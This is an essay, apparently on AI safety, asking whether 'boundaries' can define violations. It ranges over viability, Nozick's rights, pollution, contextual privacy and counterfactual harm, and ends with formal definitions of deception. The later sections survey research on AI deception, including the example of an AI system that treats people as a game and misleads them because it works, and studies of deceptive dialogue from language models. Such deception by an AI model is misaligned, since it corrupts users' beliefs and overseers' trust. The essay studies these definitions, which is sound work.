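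Different measures of persistence can disagree even for one person over one period. Suppose one treatment gives a patient exactly 10 more years, and another gives an even chance of 2 years or 24, for an average of 13. The second treatment gives a longer expected lifetime, but the first gives a higher chance of being alive in five years (100% rather than 50%). Which is better for the patient depends on how she feels about risk and what she wants to do with the time.

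Kolchinsky and Wolpert's own choice for V avoids talk of risk and lifetimes. They use negative entropy:

V = −S(p)

Here p gives the probabilities of the system's possible states at the end of the run, and S is their entropy, or uncertainty, in bits. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so a system that could be in almost any arrangement is probably dead. Low entropy is therefore necessary for staying alive, but it isn't enough. Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could keep a high score while turning into something else. A person frozen solid would also stay in a fairly narrow range of states for centuries. One can instead use the probability of remaining in a set of living states, but then someone has to specify those states.

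### Whether organisms set their own standard

Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that in their framework the scientist chooses the viability function. They argue that this choice is less arbitrary than it sounds, because a good viability function should apply to any physical system, and a system must keep existing to pursue almost any goal. They also hope that scientists may one day derive the function from how the system and its surroundings behave. By 2025 Kolchinsky and his co-authors on the survey were making the stronger claim that viability emerges from the agent's own dynamics and isn't imposed by an outsider. But they still offer more than one definition of viability, such as resisting decay into disorder or staying out of a state that resembles death.

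The stronger claim comes from work on biological autonomy by Humberto Maturana, Francisco Varela, Ezequiel Di Paolo and others. An organism makes and repairs the parts that keep it running, and it ceases to exist if that process stops. Finding sugar therefore matters to a bacterium, whatever a scientist thinks about it, in a way that staying whole does not matter to a rock. Kolchinsky and Wolpert summarise the position as holding that self-maintenance is the system's own goal, which need not come from an observer or from the system's evolutionary history. Di Paolo added that self-production alone only separates organisms that survive from those that don't. To explain how things can go better or worse for an organism that is still alive, he pointed to its ability to detect when it is nearing the limits of what it can survive and to change its behaviour in response.

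This view answers the puzzle of the virus and the nutrient well. A cell has machinery for repair and regulation, and a virus that takes over that machinery damages the cell by a standard that comes from how the cell itself works. The choice of time span also becomes less arbitrary, because it can depend on how quickly the organism uses up its reserves and renews itself.

This view is weaker as an account of what others may do to a system. A tumour cell also repairs and regulates itself, so a drug can be bad for the cell by its own standard even when a doctor is right to give it. Concluding that nobody should damage the cell requires a further premise about which systems deserve protection.

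People also care about much more than staying alive. Supporters of the autonomy approach can reply that habits, friendships and ways of life also keep themselves going, and so have their own standards. On that account, the husband who locks up his wife destroys the way of life she was maintaining, even if she survives. But a smoking habit also keeps itself going, since each cigarette helps produce the craving for the next. Helping a smoker quit ends one self-maintaining pattern for the sake of others, and the fact that they all maintain themselves doesn't determine which should be preserved.

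## The view that the norms must be stated openly

A fourth view holds that no measurement at a boundary, whether of information, prediction error or survival, is enough on its own to distinguish a violation from a welcome crossing. If a smoking habit and a friendship both keep themselves going, for example, somebody has to decide which of them deserves protection. On this view, anyone who draws the distinction should state the norms it depends on, so that people can argue about them directly. That is hard to do when the norms are implicit in the choice of a perception side or a viability function.

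### Narrow boundaries and wide ones

An argument for this view appeared in the 2024 discussion of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. A commenter suspected that any definition of a boundary would fail in at least one of two ways. A narrow boundary would leave several obvious ways to torture or destroy a person without piercing it. If the boundary were wide enough to rule these out, it would be unworkable, because everyone else's would be equally wide and people would pierce one another's all the time.

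As an example of a wide boundary, the commenter described someone who claims an entire US state and expects to be safe as long as nobody pierces it. If all ten million residents of a state did this, each would have 9,999,999 intruders. Ordinary life could continue only if most of these intrusions were acceptable, and the commenter thought the scheme would then reduce to "some kind of 'implied consent' framework". Rules about what people implicitly agree to, rather than the boundary, would decide every case. The commenter concluded that no reasonably precise definition could both be useful and come close to guaranteeing safety.

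Benjamin Sturgeon, another participant, gave killing a person's family and isolating the person as examples of the narrow failure. davidad, who defends the boundaries idea, gave a similar case in judging that destroying someone's food almost surely doesn't pierce their boundary. Sturgeon also asked how anyone could help a person without disturbing their boundaries if those boundaries extended to the things the person cares about.

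A participant replied that the commenter had asserted this about all boundaries without proving it. It might be true of most definitions, but a proof would have to show that no boundary can keep out all the information that would cause a violation while admitting information that wouldn't.

The reply is right, although part of the proof exists. The example of the two cooks covers definitions that use only amounts of mutual information, but nobody has proved the same for definitions with richer inputs. The discussion does contain a conjecture about definitions that describe only the state of the boundary and not the inside. According to the conjecture, most such definitions will either let an adversary damage the inside or restrict the outside world so much that this also damages the inside.

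The conjecture rests on counting the possible definitions, so even if it is true, a careful designer might find a rare good one. But the designer would need to know something about the preferences of whoever is inside the boundary to recognise it, because "damage" here means a change for the worse by those preferences.

### Nozick's line around a person

Political philosophers faced this problem fifty years earlier. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that individual rights strictly limit what anyone may do to a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that he concluded the only legitimate state is a minimal one that protects rights of life, liberty, property and contract. davidad's "night watchman" is named after this state.

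Nozick imagines a line in "moral space" around each person. The person's rights determine where the line is, so a thief can cross it by taking a bicycle from a shed that the owner never visits. Others may cross the line with the person's consent. Nozick asks whether crossings without consent should be forbidden, or permitted as long as the person who crosses pays compensation. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off, by the victim's own standards, than if the crossing had not happened.

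He gives several reasons against permitting every crossing that comes with compensation. One is the fear this would cause. If the law let people break a stranger's arm and then pay for it, everyone would worry about being next. An attacker could compensate the victim, but not all the people who were afraid but were never attacked.

Another reason concerns price. Suppose Ana would sell her piano for as little as £1,000 and a neighbour would pay up to £3,000. If they bargain, they will probably settle on a price in between. If the neighbour may take the piano and compensate her, he owes only £1,000 and keeps the whole £2,000 gain.

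But forbidding every crossing without consent would be too strict. Some crossings are accidents, so nobody could have asked permission. In other cases, the person acting can't tell in advance whom the act will affect, or finding and asking everyone would cost more than the act is worth. Nozick would therefore permit some crossings with compensation, when people don't dread them and prior agreement is impossible or too expensive.

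A cyclist who skids into Ana and a thug who attacks her may break the same bone with the same force. Nozick would forbid the attack but might let the cyclist compensate her for the accident. His reasons concern what people fear, what compensation they would accept and how difficult it is to ask them, and we couldn't learn any of these by measuring the impact.

### Smoke, traffic and tiny risks

Pollution is a difficult case for any strict ban on crossings. Theories of natural rights in the tradition of John Locke usually favour leaving business alone, but Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argued that they look quite different when applied to pollution. Smoke from a factory enters the neighbours' lungs without their permission. If the neighbours have a strict right against this, the factory has to close, and people can't use their fireplaces either.

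The philosopher David Sobel made a similar objection in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* (2012). If people own their bodies so completely that others may not interfere with them even slightly, then driving is wrong, because exhaust reaches other people's bodies and every trip carries a small risk of hitting someone.

A minimum size for forbidden crossings doesn't solve this, because small risks add up. Suppose that each of a million drivers gives Ana a one-in-50-billion chance of dying in a given year. She wouldn't notice or care about what any single driver does, but together they give her a chance of about 1 in 50,000. A rule applied to each driver separately either permits the whole risk or forbids all driving. A participant in the 2024 discussion similarly worried that one AI system might add a small amount of toxic gas to the air, and a billion of them could make the planet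 uninhabitable.

Nozick doubted that the natural-rights tradition had a principled way to decide how probable a harm must be before imposing the risk violates someone's rights. He suggested permitting polluting activities whose benefits exceed their costs, including the cost of the pollution, and he wanted polluters to compensate the people they affect. This would keep useful factories open, but it requires someone to put a value on clean air.

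Rothbard gives one of several libertarian replies in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982). He starts from the idea that law is a set of prohibitions enforced with violence, so it should cover only some bad behaviour. He treats smoke or noise that interferes with people's use of their property as an invasion. Crossings that nobody can perceive, such as radio waves, are invasions only if someone can prove that they do harm. This rule allows radio broadcasting and breathing out, but it also requires strict proof that a particular polluter harmed a particular victim, which Ana could never provide against any one of a million drivers.

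American Scientist's *How Property Rights Can Fight Pollution* (2020) accepts much more of the strict conclusion. It calls toxic contamination trespass and blames old court decisions for letting pollutants freely enter people's homes. Even this position depends on the word "toxic", which separates harmful substances from the many harmless ones that drift across a garden fence.

Another reply is that rights have a limited purpose. Wildavsky, in *Pollution as Moral Coercion*, observes that bad things happen all the time and that libertarianism, unlike the welfare state, doesn't aim to protect people from misfortune. This is a fair point about harms nobody causes, such as hail damage, but it is less convincing about smoke from a fire that someone chose to light.

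I think the libertarian philosopher Eric Mack gives the best reply. He argues that rights exist to let people live their own lives, so a sensible account of them has to leave everyone some "elbow room". Rights that made it wrong to light a stove or walk down a street would defeat their own purpose. Mack's principle explains why small intrusions are acceptable without requiring us to weigh harms and benefits each time, though we must still judge which activities people need room for.

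Sobel thinks such exceptions create a problem for the libertarians who make them. If a slight intrusion is permissible because it is slight and does a lot of good, then a small tax on a rich person to relieve severe poverty may be permissible too, which many libertarians deny. This isn't a problem for someone who supports the tax, but anyone who wants a usable ban on crossings still has to say which intrusions are small enough to allow and what purposes justify them.

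### What a patient tells a doctor

Information that leaves a person raises the same difficulty as smoke that enters. Suppose Ana tells her doctor that she has depression, and a clerk at the clinic tells her employer. If one person in ten has depression, learning whether an employee has it gives the employer about 0.47 bits on average. Her doctor may send a specialist millions of bits of scans and test results without wronging her.

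The philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum explains the difference with her theory of contextual integrity, which she introduced in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and developed in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). On her account, every social setting has norms about information, and a disclosure violates privacy when it breaks them. A complete norm specifies whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is and on what terms it may be shared. Such terms include medical confidentiality, the subject's consent, a legal requirement and mutual confiding between friends.

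Four disclosures show how little this has to do with the amount of information, or with exfiltration, which bypasses speech and movement:

| Disclosure | Amount | Exfiltration | Usual medical norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana tells her doctor about her depression | 0.47 bits | 0 | Kept |
| With her consent, a laboratory reads her genes from a blood sample | Millions of bits | High | Kept |
| The clinic tells a health agency that she has tuberculosis, as the law requires | Under 1 bit | 0 | Kept |
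| The clinic tells her employer about her depression | 0.47 bits | 0 | Broken |

The last disclosure causes no exfiltration because the information left Ana earlier, when she spoke. By the time the clerk writes to Ana's employer, the information is already in the clinic's files. An observer who has read the files can predict the letter without knowing anything more about Ana's mind. The wrong happens between two other parties, entirely outside her boundary.

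Nissenbaum's theory doesn't reduce to consent either. The clinic may report tuberculosis even if Ana objects, because the rule exists to stop an infection that could kill other people. It also wouldn't be enough for the clerk to point out that Ana chose to reveal her depression, because she revealed it to a doctor, for treatment.

Relying on existing norms is a problem when those norms are bad. Doctors once commonly told a husband about his wife's illness before telling her, and this would have been acceptable under a theory that only compared disclosures with custom. Nissenbaum presumes that existing norms are justified but allows people to challenge them by asking whether a different norm would better serve the purposes of the setting, such as curing patients, and wider values such as fairness and freedom. Confidentiality, for example, serves medicine as well as the patient, because patients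 who expect their employers to hear everything may hide symptoms from their doctors.

Settings can also overlap. If Ana's employer runs a health programme for its staff, the programme's nurse belongs to both a clinic and a company, and people may disagree about whose norms apply. The theory identifies what they disagree about but doesn't determine which norms apply.

Openly stated norms can still be mathematically exact. In 2006 Nissenbaum and three computer scientists, Adam Barth, Anupam Datta and John Mitchell, expressed such norms in a formal logic that describes events over time. They used it to represent parts of US privacy laws, including the one that covers medical records. A computer can check a record of messages against rules written this way.

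### A measure of harm that names its values

Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson took this approach to harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had done something else. Their measure needs a utility function U, which scores how good each outcome is for the person, and a default action, which is what the agent is compared with. In simplified form:

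harm = E[ max(0, U(default outcome) − U(actual outcome)) ]

E is an average over what might have happened under the default action, given everything known about what did happen. The maximum with zero means that only losses count as harm. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities exchanged. Richens and his co-authors prove that the two account exactly for the change in expected utility:

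E[U(action)] − E[U(default)] = expected benefit − expected harm

One of their examples shows why it is useful to separate them. Half of all patients with a certain disease recover without treatment. Treatment A cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment B cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The default is no treatment, and survival is worth 1 and death 0. For 100 patients:

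| Treatment | Survivors | Saved by the treatment | Killed by it who would have lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 40 | 10 |

Both treatments add 30 survivors, so survival alone gives no reason to prefer either. But B kills ten people who would have recovered, and most doctors would choose A. A decision-maker can account for this harm by multiplying it by a weight and subtracting the result from expected utility. With a weight of 1, A scores 80 and B scores 70. The weight is also a value judgement, and it appears in the formula, where anyone can question it.

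The measure also makes it easier to trace earlier disagreements to a particular part of the formula. Suppose the husband locks his wife in a safe and comfortable house, and the default is leaving her free. He does her no harm if U counts only years of life, but a great deal if U also counts the freedom to go out. The formula doesn't determine which U is correct, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that watching the wife's behaviour wouldn't settle it without further assumptions.

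The default matters just as much. Lakin gives the example of a man who has a heart attack. People expect a passing doctor to save him, but not a passing mule farmer. Suppose treatment would save the man, but the farmer and the doctor both walk past and he dies. If the farmer's default is to walk past and the doctor's is to treat him, the farmer's harm is 0 and the doctor's is 1, although they did the same thing.

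A different default also handles the case of the jailer who takes over a prison and thickens its walls, which pierces nobody's boundary on davidad's definition. If the default is to unlock the doors, he harms every prisoner who would have preferred to leave, but if it is to carry on as before, he harms none of them.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern reach a similar conclusion with a different definition. They use a default level of utility instead of a default action, and they state that verdicts depend "very much" on this level and on the utility function. For example, when a parent refuses a child ice cream, one might score the result by the parent's idea of what is good for the child. A default level also helps with gifts. If a friend thinks of giving Ana a bicycle and then keeps it, she is worse off than if he had given it to her,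 but she has not fallen below the level she could expect.

### Lakin's proposal for the default

Richens and his co-authors explain how to find the default in some cases but offer no general method. Lakin replied that boundaries could provide one. He starts from the premise that Alice and Bob can't control each other's actions or observe each other's experience, which he calls "individual sovereignty". He argues that because relying on forcing people to do what they haven't agreed to is unworkable, the default is for everyone to mind their own business.

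People can then add a limited number of agreements. A doctor who takes on a patient agrees to treat them, which changes the doctor's default but not the mule farmer's. Some countries have laws that require bystanders to help a person in danger. Lakin thinks these laws fit his scheme because everyone "agrees" to them by living in that society.

This is a sensible starting point for dealings between strangers. It explains why a passer-by who keeps his money does no harm while a pickpocket does, and it fits the common belief that people may do as they like with their own lives. Its foundation is weaker than it looks, because people do control one another to some extent. If Alice couldn't interfere with Bob, nobody would need a rule against it. Lakin's premise has to be that she shouldn't, or that a society that depended on such interference would work badly. Both are norms, even if most people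 would accept them.

In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume objected to the idea that people agree to a country's laws by living there. He compared it to telling a man who was carried onto a ship asleep that he consents to the captain's authority by staying on board, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Most people never chose the country whose laws bind them, and many can't afford to leave. A rescue law may be fair, but its fairness probably comes from the good it does with little burden on rescuers, not from residents' agreement. Lakin's agreement is also very close to the implied consent that the commenter expected would replace wide boundaries.

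Even if Lakin is right about the default, the measure also requires a utility function, which his proposal doesn't supply. The rule of minding one's own business requires a surgeon to leave strangers alone, but it provides no way to compare a longer life with a less painful one.

### What the boundary still contributes

Boundaries remain useful when the norms come from elsewhere, because they help identify whose interests are at stake. *Nozick’s Libertarian Theory of Justice* explains that failing to fulfil a duty owed to someone wrongs that person and isn't simply a bad event. When a nurse holds a needle to Ana's arm, the boundary identifies Ana as the person who must consent, however enthusiastic her employer is about vaccination.

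Somebody still has to decide which boundaries matter. A participant in the 2024 discussion argued that friendships, families and companies have boundaries of their own, because people act together to preserve them. They wanted a mathematical weighting that would naturally give individual humans most of the importance. Another participant asked why the rule shouldn't just name humans explicitly. The reply was that this might work as a backstop but could leave out dogs, or people outside the protected group. But a weighting that gave dogs the right importance would also need some account of what makes it right.

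Boundaries also help an inspector find possible wrongs. An inspector who watches Ana's body, her home and her medical records can ignore most of what happens in the world and still find many of the events that could wrong her. The inspector can then apply the relevant norm to each event, such as a norm about consent, confidentiality or manipulation. But the search can't be limited to boundaries, because it would miss the case where Steve's enemy hurts minds that Steve cares about without ever coming near him.

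Computer security already separates deciding who should have access from enforcing that decision. Lakin's essay suggests encrypting important computing systems so that only the programs that need to read or change a particular resource have the keys. In a hospital, the keys could let Ana's doctor open her file and keep her employer out. The encryption would enforce that boundary very reliably, but only after someone had decided that the doctor needs the file and the employer doesn't.

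## First test: deception

We need a norm to decide who may read a medical file, but we might not need one to distinguish a lie from an honest report. A successful lie moves the hearer's beliefs further from the truth, and information theory can measure how far. If such a measure could define deception, the flow-based definition of a boundary violation might need only a small fix.

### Accuracy and the lying guide

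Counting shared bits could not distinguish the honest mushroom guide from the one who always lies, because the forager's belief and the truth share 1 bit in both cases. Now suppose the forager starts out 50% sure that a mushroom is safe and becomes 90% sure of whatever the guide says. The forager's surprise at the truth is log₂(1/q) bits, where q is now the probability the forager gives to the truth. This is the same formula as for prediction error.

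| | Probability given to the truth | Surprise at the truth | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the guide speaks | 50% | 1 bit | |
| After an honest report | 90% | 0.15 bits | −0.85 bits |
| After a lie | 10% | 3.32 bits | +2.32 bits |

The change in surprise has opposite signs for the honest guide and the liar. This measure also detects the guide who always says "safe". A hearer who trusts this guide gains 0.85 bits of accuracy when the mushroom is safe and loses 2.32 when it is deadly, an average loss of 0.74 bits.

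Accuracy passes this test because it depends on what a belief is about. To calculate the forager's accuracy, someone has to establish which of his states of mind means "safe" and which means "deadly", which a count of bits can't show. They might do this by watching which state makes him eat.

### Misinformation on expectation

The test for deception that davidad suggested adding to boundaries is built on this kind of accuracy. Mariven sets it out in *a criteron for deception*. Alice deceives Bob with a statement s if she expects it to make him more surprised to learn the truth as she understands it:

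E[ S_B(ω | s) ] > E[ S_B(ω) ]

Here ω is the true state of the world, S_B(ω) is Bob's surprise on learning it, and S_B(ω | s) is his surprise if he has already heard the statement s. E is an average over what Alice thinks may be true and what she thinks Bob may believe. Mariven summarizes deception as "misinformation on expectation".

Because the average uses Alice's beliefs, an honest mistake isn't deception, but a confident guess can be. Suppose a car dealer has no idea whether a car has been in a crash but firmly denies it, and expects this to move the buyer from 50% to 90% confidence that it hasn't. He should expect to make the buyer 0.74 bits less accurate. His denial would be deceptive unless he were at least 73% sure it was true. The criterion therefore covers what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech made without regard for whether it is true. *Machine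 Bullshit* (2025) studies this in language models.

Mariven first considered a simpler rule, under which Alice deceives Bob if she expects to move his view of the world away from hers. Suppose a patient who knows no cardiology honestly describes some strange symptoms to a cardiologist. Both start by thinking ten conditions equally likely, and the patient expects the cardiologist to end up 90% sure of one of them and to be right nine times in ten. The distance between their beliefs, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, should then rise from zero to about 2.5 bits, so the patient's honest description is deceptive under the simpler rule. It isn't deceptive under the final criterion, because the cardiologist's expected surprise at the truth falls from 3.3 bits to 0.8.

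The criterion applies to any system that models the world and what others believe, and uses those models to choose what to show them. It doesn't mention intention. Mariven's example is an AI system that treats people as a game to win and misleads them only because the misleading message works best.

However, adding up surprise over the whole world can hide a lie. Suppose Sam is selling a house and tells a buyer ten unrelated truths about it, each of which raises the buyer's confidence in that truth from 50% to 90%, and one lie about the foundations. The truths remove 8.5 bits of surprise and the lie adds 2.3, so Sam's speech as a whole brings the buyer closer to the truth. Judging each sentence separately would catch the lie, but it would miss sentences that mislead only in combination. Giving more weight to the foundations would solve the problem, provided someone knows what matters to the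 buyer. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) leaves open a similar question, whether it is deceptive to make someone's beliefs slightly worse overall but better on the points that affect their decision.

### Skyrms and the three kinds of female

Fireflies and butterflies mislead other animals without modelling anyone's beliefs. To cover such cases, the philosopher Brian Skyrms defined deception in 2010 for a simple game between a sender and a receiver. The sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both players' payoffs depend on the state and the act.

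Skyrms defines a signal as misinformation if it lowers the receiver's probability for the true state or raises it for a false one. He counts it as deception if the sender sends such signals systematically and gains from them while the receiver loses. He measures gain and loss by comparing each player's payoff with what they would have got if the receiver had known the truth.

Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, illustrate the definition with one of Skyrms's own games. In the game, a species has three equally common types of female. A female signals something about her type, and the male chooses where they mate. In each cell below, the first number is the female's payoff and the second is the male's.

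| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal and aquatic females use another. A male who receives the shared signal thinks the female is equally likely to be terrestrial or amphibious. He chooses the beach, where he is sure to get 8, because either land or water would give him only 5 on average.

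If the female is amphibious, her signal is deceptive under Skyrms's definition. It raises the male's probability that she is terrestrial, which she is not, from one third to one half. She gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10.

Fallis and Lewis reply with the example of a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you turn over the third, which is empty. Your probabilities change from one third each to one half, one half and zero, as the male's did. Yet you have learned something, and your surprise at the truth falls from 1.58 bits to 1. Ruling out a false possibility always raises the probabilities of the others, including the false ones, so Skyrms's test counts what you learned as misinformation.

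They also object to his measure of gain. In another of their games, the sender earns 4 from a misleading signal and would earn nothing if the receiver knew the truth. But she would earn 12 from an uninformative signal. A sender who misleads in this game is making a mistake, so her supposed gain doesn't explain why she does it.

Their own proposal broadly follows Skyrms's view. A signal is deceptive if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall, and this is no accident because the sender benefits, for example when evolution selects for the signal. The receiver doesn't have to lose anything, since a loss wouldn't help explain why the sender misleads, and requiring one would exclude white lies.

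Suppose, for example, that in the same species terrestrial females give signal 1 seven times in nine and signal 2 otherwise, amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females give signal 3. An amphibious female who gives signal 1 lowers the male's probability for her true type from 1/3 to 2/9, which raises his surprise at the truth from 1.58 bits to 2.17. She gets 10, the highest payoff available to her, so she has no reason to change.

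But the male goes to the beach after signal 1 or signal 2 and gets 8, just as he did when the two types shared a vaguer signal that misled nobody. The deception leaves him no worse off than he was with the shared signal. So a definition that correctly identifies deception does not necessarily identify harm.

### The firefly and the empty cup

Predatory *Photuris* fireflies are a harder case. A female imitates the mating flash of another species and eats the males who respond. *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* assigns probabilities to a fictional version. A male enters an area that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and otherwise nothing. When the imitation is new, he takes a flash as proof of a mate, and his probability for a predator drops to zero. After many generations, males have adapted and take a flash to mean a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator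 with probability 1/3.

A predator's flash lowers an adapted male's surprise at the truth by 1 bit. He is better informed than before, but if he judges the risk worth taking, she eats him. Fallis and Lewis accept that this makes her flash sneaky but no longer deceptive.

A reader of the essay objected that the flash still wrongly raises the male's probability for a mate, and that this draws him in. The flash does make him 1 bit less accurate about whether a mate is there. But turning over an empty cup can also reduce accuracy on a single question. If the ball is under the second cup, turning over the third makes you less accurate about whether it is under the first. The firefly and the cup change probabilities in the same way, but they differ because the firefly profits from the male's approach.

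One could also change what the hearer's beliefs are compared with. In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), the economist Joel Sobel calls a message deceptive if the sender could have sent another that would have left the hearer closer to the truth, in a sense he defines exactly.

This comparison handles a case from the discussion of the firefly essay. Someone is searching for an object that is equally likely to lie north, east, south or west. Two witnesses in three are helpful, and the rest want the search to fail. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so surprise at the truth falls by 0.4 bits. But the probability for south rises to 2/3, so the seeker walks the wrong way.

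The seeker is worse informed according to the Brier score, another standard measure of accuracy, which adds up squared errors. The two measures therefore give different results on whether the witness misled the seeker. Under Sobel's definition the witness did deceive the seeker, because saying "north" would have raised the seeker's probability for north to 2/3.

The drawback of comparing people's beliefs with what they could have been is that withholding information becomes deceptive too. In Sobel's model, telling part of the truth is deceptive when the sender could have told all of it. A shopkeeper who doesn't mention that the shop next door is cheaper would then deceive every customer. Whether to use this comparison or compare people's beliefs with what they were before depends on how much the speaker owes them, which no measure of accuracy includes.

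### Definitions for AI agents

AI researchers want a definition they can apply to a system without first deciding whether it has a mind. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, use games in which a diagram shows which variables affect which others. On their definition, S deceives T about a proposition if three conditions hold:

1. S intends to bring about T's decision.
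2. T believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. S does not believe it.

They define belief and intention by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had known the proposition was false. An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, meaning it would have acted differently if the effect had already been guaranteed.

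In the main example, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It defends or retreats, and then an enemy that can't see its strength decides whether to attack. The enemy wants to attack only if the army is weak. The army gains 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for choosing the action that suits its strength, which is retreating if it is weak. In one stable outcome, the army always defends, and the enemy attacks only if the army retreats. A weak army then earns 2 points by defending and would earn 1 by retreating.

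The weak army meets all three conditions. It defends to prevent an attack. The enemy acts as though the army were strong, and would have attacked if it had known the army was weak. The army doesn't count as believing that it is strong, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak.

An army that always defends gives the enemy no information by defending, so counting bits doesn't reveal the bluff. Comparing the enemy's beliefs before and after doesn't reveal it either, because the enemy is 90% sure that the army is strong both before and after seeing the defence. The definition does cover this kind of bluff, which works by leaving a false belief in place.

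It also excludes accidents. A submarine that sends the correct position of a minefield doesn't deceive another submarine if noise garbles the message, and a tennis umpire who misjudges a ball doesn't deceive the players. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not reveal an agent's beliefs and intentions, the same obstacle Armstrong and Mindermann found in inferring preferences. They also note that treating belief as all or nothing loses some precision.

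Later researchers have not settled on one definition. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) keeps the three conditions. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) drops intention and counts any signal from an AI system as deception if it leads people to false beliefs and then to actions that benefit the system. This is close to Skyrms's approach. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39% of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition.

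There is some evidence about which measure matches ordinary judgment. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues asked 50 people to rate how deceptive a speaker was in a house sale, a consultation about nutrition, and small talk between colleagues. They compared the ratings with two kinds of loss to the listener, one in the accuracy of beliefs and one in practical results:

| Setting | Correlation with loss of accuracy | Correlation with practical loss | Correlation with both combined |
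|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Nutrition | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Small talk | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

Accuracy did better than practical loss in every setting, though the relationship was strong only in the house sale. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) then studied conversations between language models. One existing measure recorded how much the listener's beliefs changed, which didn't distinguish misleading from informing, since both change beliefs. A new measure, how far the beliefs ended up from the truth, matched human judgments of deception more closely than any existing measure tested.

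### Helpful falsehoods and cruel truths

These results concern what people call deceptive, and something can be deceptive without being wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) treats the definition of deception and its morality as separate questions. Defining deception by accuracy might work fairly well and still fail to separate violations from welcome crossings.

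Some falsehoods improve a hearer's beliefs. A teacher who tells a child that the Earth is a perfect ball is slightly wrong, but a child who thought it was flat ends up with a more accurate belief. Judging the statement by its effect on accuracy gives the right result here. A deliberate lie with the same effect is harder to judge. Suppose Ana is 90% sure that an investment fund is honest. Her brother knows it's a fraud but can't persuade her, so he falsely claims to have seen a confidential report. She becomes 90% sure that the fund is a fraud, and her surprise at the truth falls from 3.32 bits to 0.15.

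Ana now also has a false belief about a report, but that matters much less to her savings. She might thank her brother, or she might equally object that he should never lie to her, even to correct a mistake. Adding up how accurate her beliefs are doesn't account for that objection.

Kind lies cause the opposite problem. A doctor gives a patient a sugar pill and calls it a strong painkiller, and the pain eases because the patient believes it. Judged by accuracy alone, this is as bad as a swindle that misleads by the same number of bits. Sobel separates deception from damage partly because of such cases, and gives the example of a doctor who hides the details of a fatal diagnosis to spare the patient. Whether this wrongs the patient seems to depend on whether the patient would want to know, but the loss of accuracy is the same either way. Poker players also mislead one another without wronging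 anyone, because they agreed to a game that includes bluffing.

Accuracy works better as a test for true statements chosen to mislead, which psychologists call "paltering". *JANUS* (2026) draws on their work to study how language models distort true facts. Mariven's example is the claim that a politician "is letting violent criminals run free", based on a vote seven years earlier against longer minimum sentences. The speaker may be able to defend every word, but expects listeners to imagine open prison gates. The claim counts as deceptive under Mariven's criterion, which depends on the resulting belief rather than the wording.

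But a true statement can also wound because the hearer believes it. Suppose someone tells a grieving father, correctly and only to hurt him, that calling an ambulance sooner would have saved his son. The father's beliefs become more accurate, as did those of Ana's employer when a clerk revealed her depression. Neither act is deception, so Mariven's criterion correctly excludes both, but a definition of violation that relied on accuracy would not count them as violations.

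### How thin a value accuracy is

People can measure the accuracy of a belief without valuing accuracy. A swindler and the victim's lawyer can agree on how far the victim's belief was from the truth. The value judgment is the claim that making someone's beliefs less accurate wrongs them.

That value assumes little about people's goals, because it leaves open what they do with the truth. A forager and a poisoner both benefit from knowing which mushrooms are deadly. An AI system could therefore follow a rule against making people's beliefs less accurate without first learning most of their preferences, which is much of what Critch hoped to gain by using bits.

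The rule still needs some judgments about people's interests, such as that the foundations of a house matter more than ten facts about its wallpaper, or that a patient may ask not to hear a diagnosis. Without such judgments, the rule would forbid surprise parties and allow the cruelty to the father. Accuracy works best as a presumption against misleading people, which other considerations can outweigh. It is no guide to harms that don't involve false beliefs.

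### One fraud, four views

Suppose Luca is buying Sam's house, which is worth £300,000 if the foundations are sound and £220,000 if they are failing. Luca thinks the two are equally likely and will pay whatever he thinks the house is worth on average. Sam knows the foundations are failing but tells Luca a surveyor has approved them, so Luca becomes 90% sure they are sound and pays £292,000. Sam's claim raises Luca's surprise at the truth by 2.32 bits, but infiltration is zero.

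If a violation requires a break in the normal channels, Sam has committed none, because his lie, like the brass ring trick, went through those channels. Under Mariven's criterion, both would be violations.

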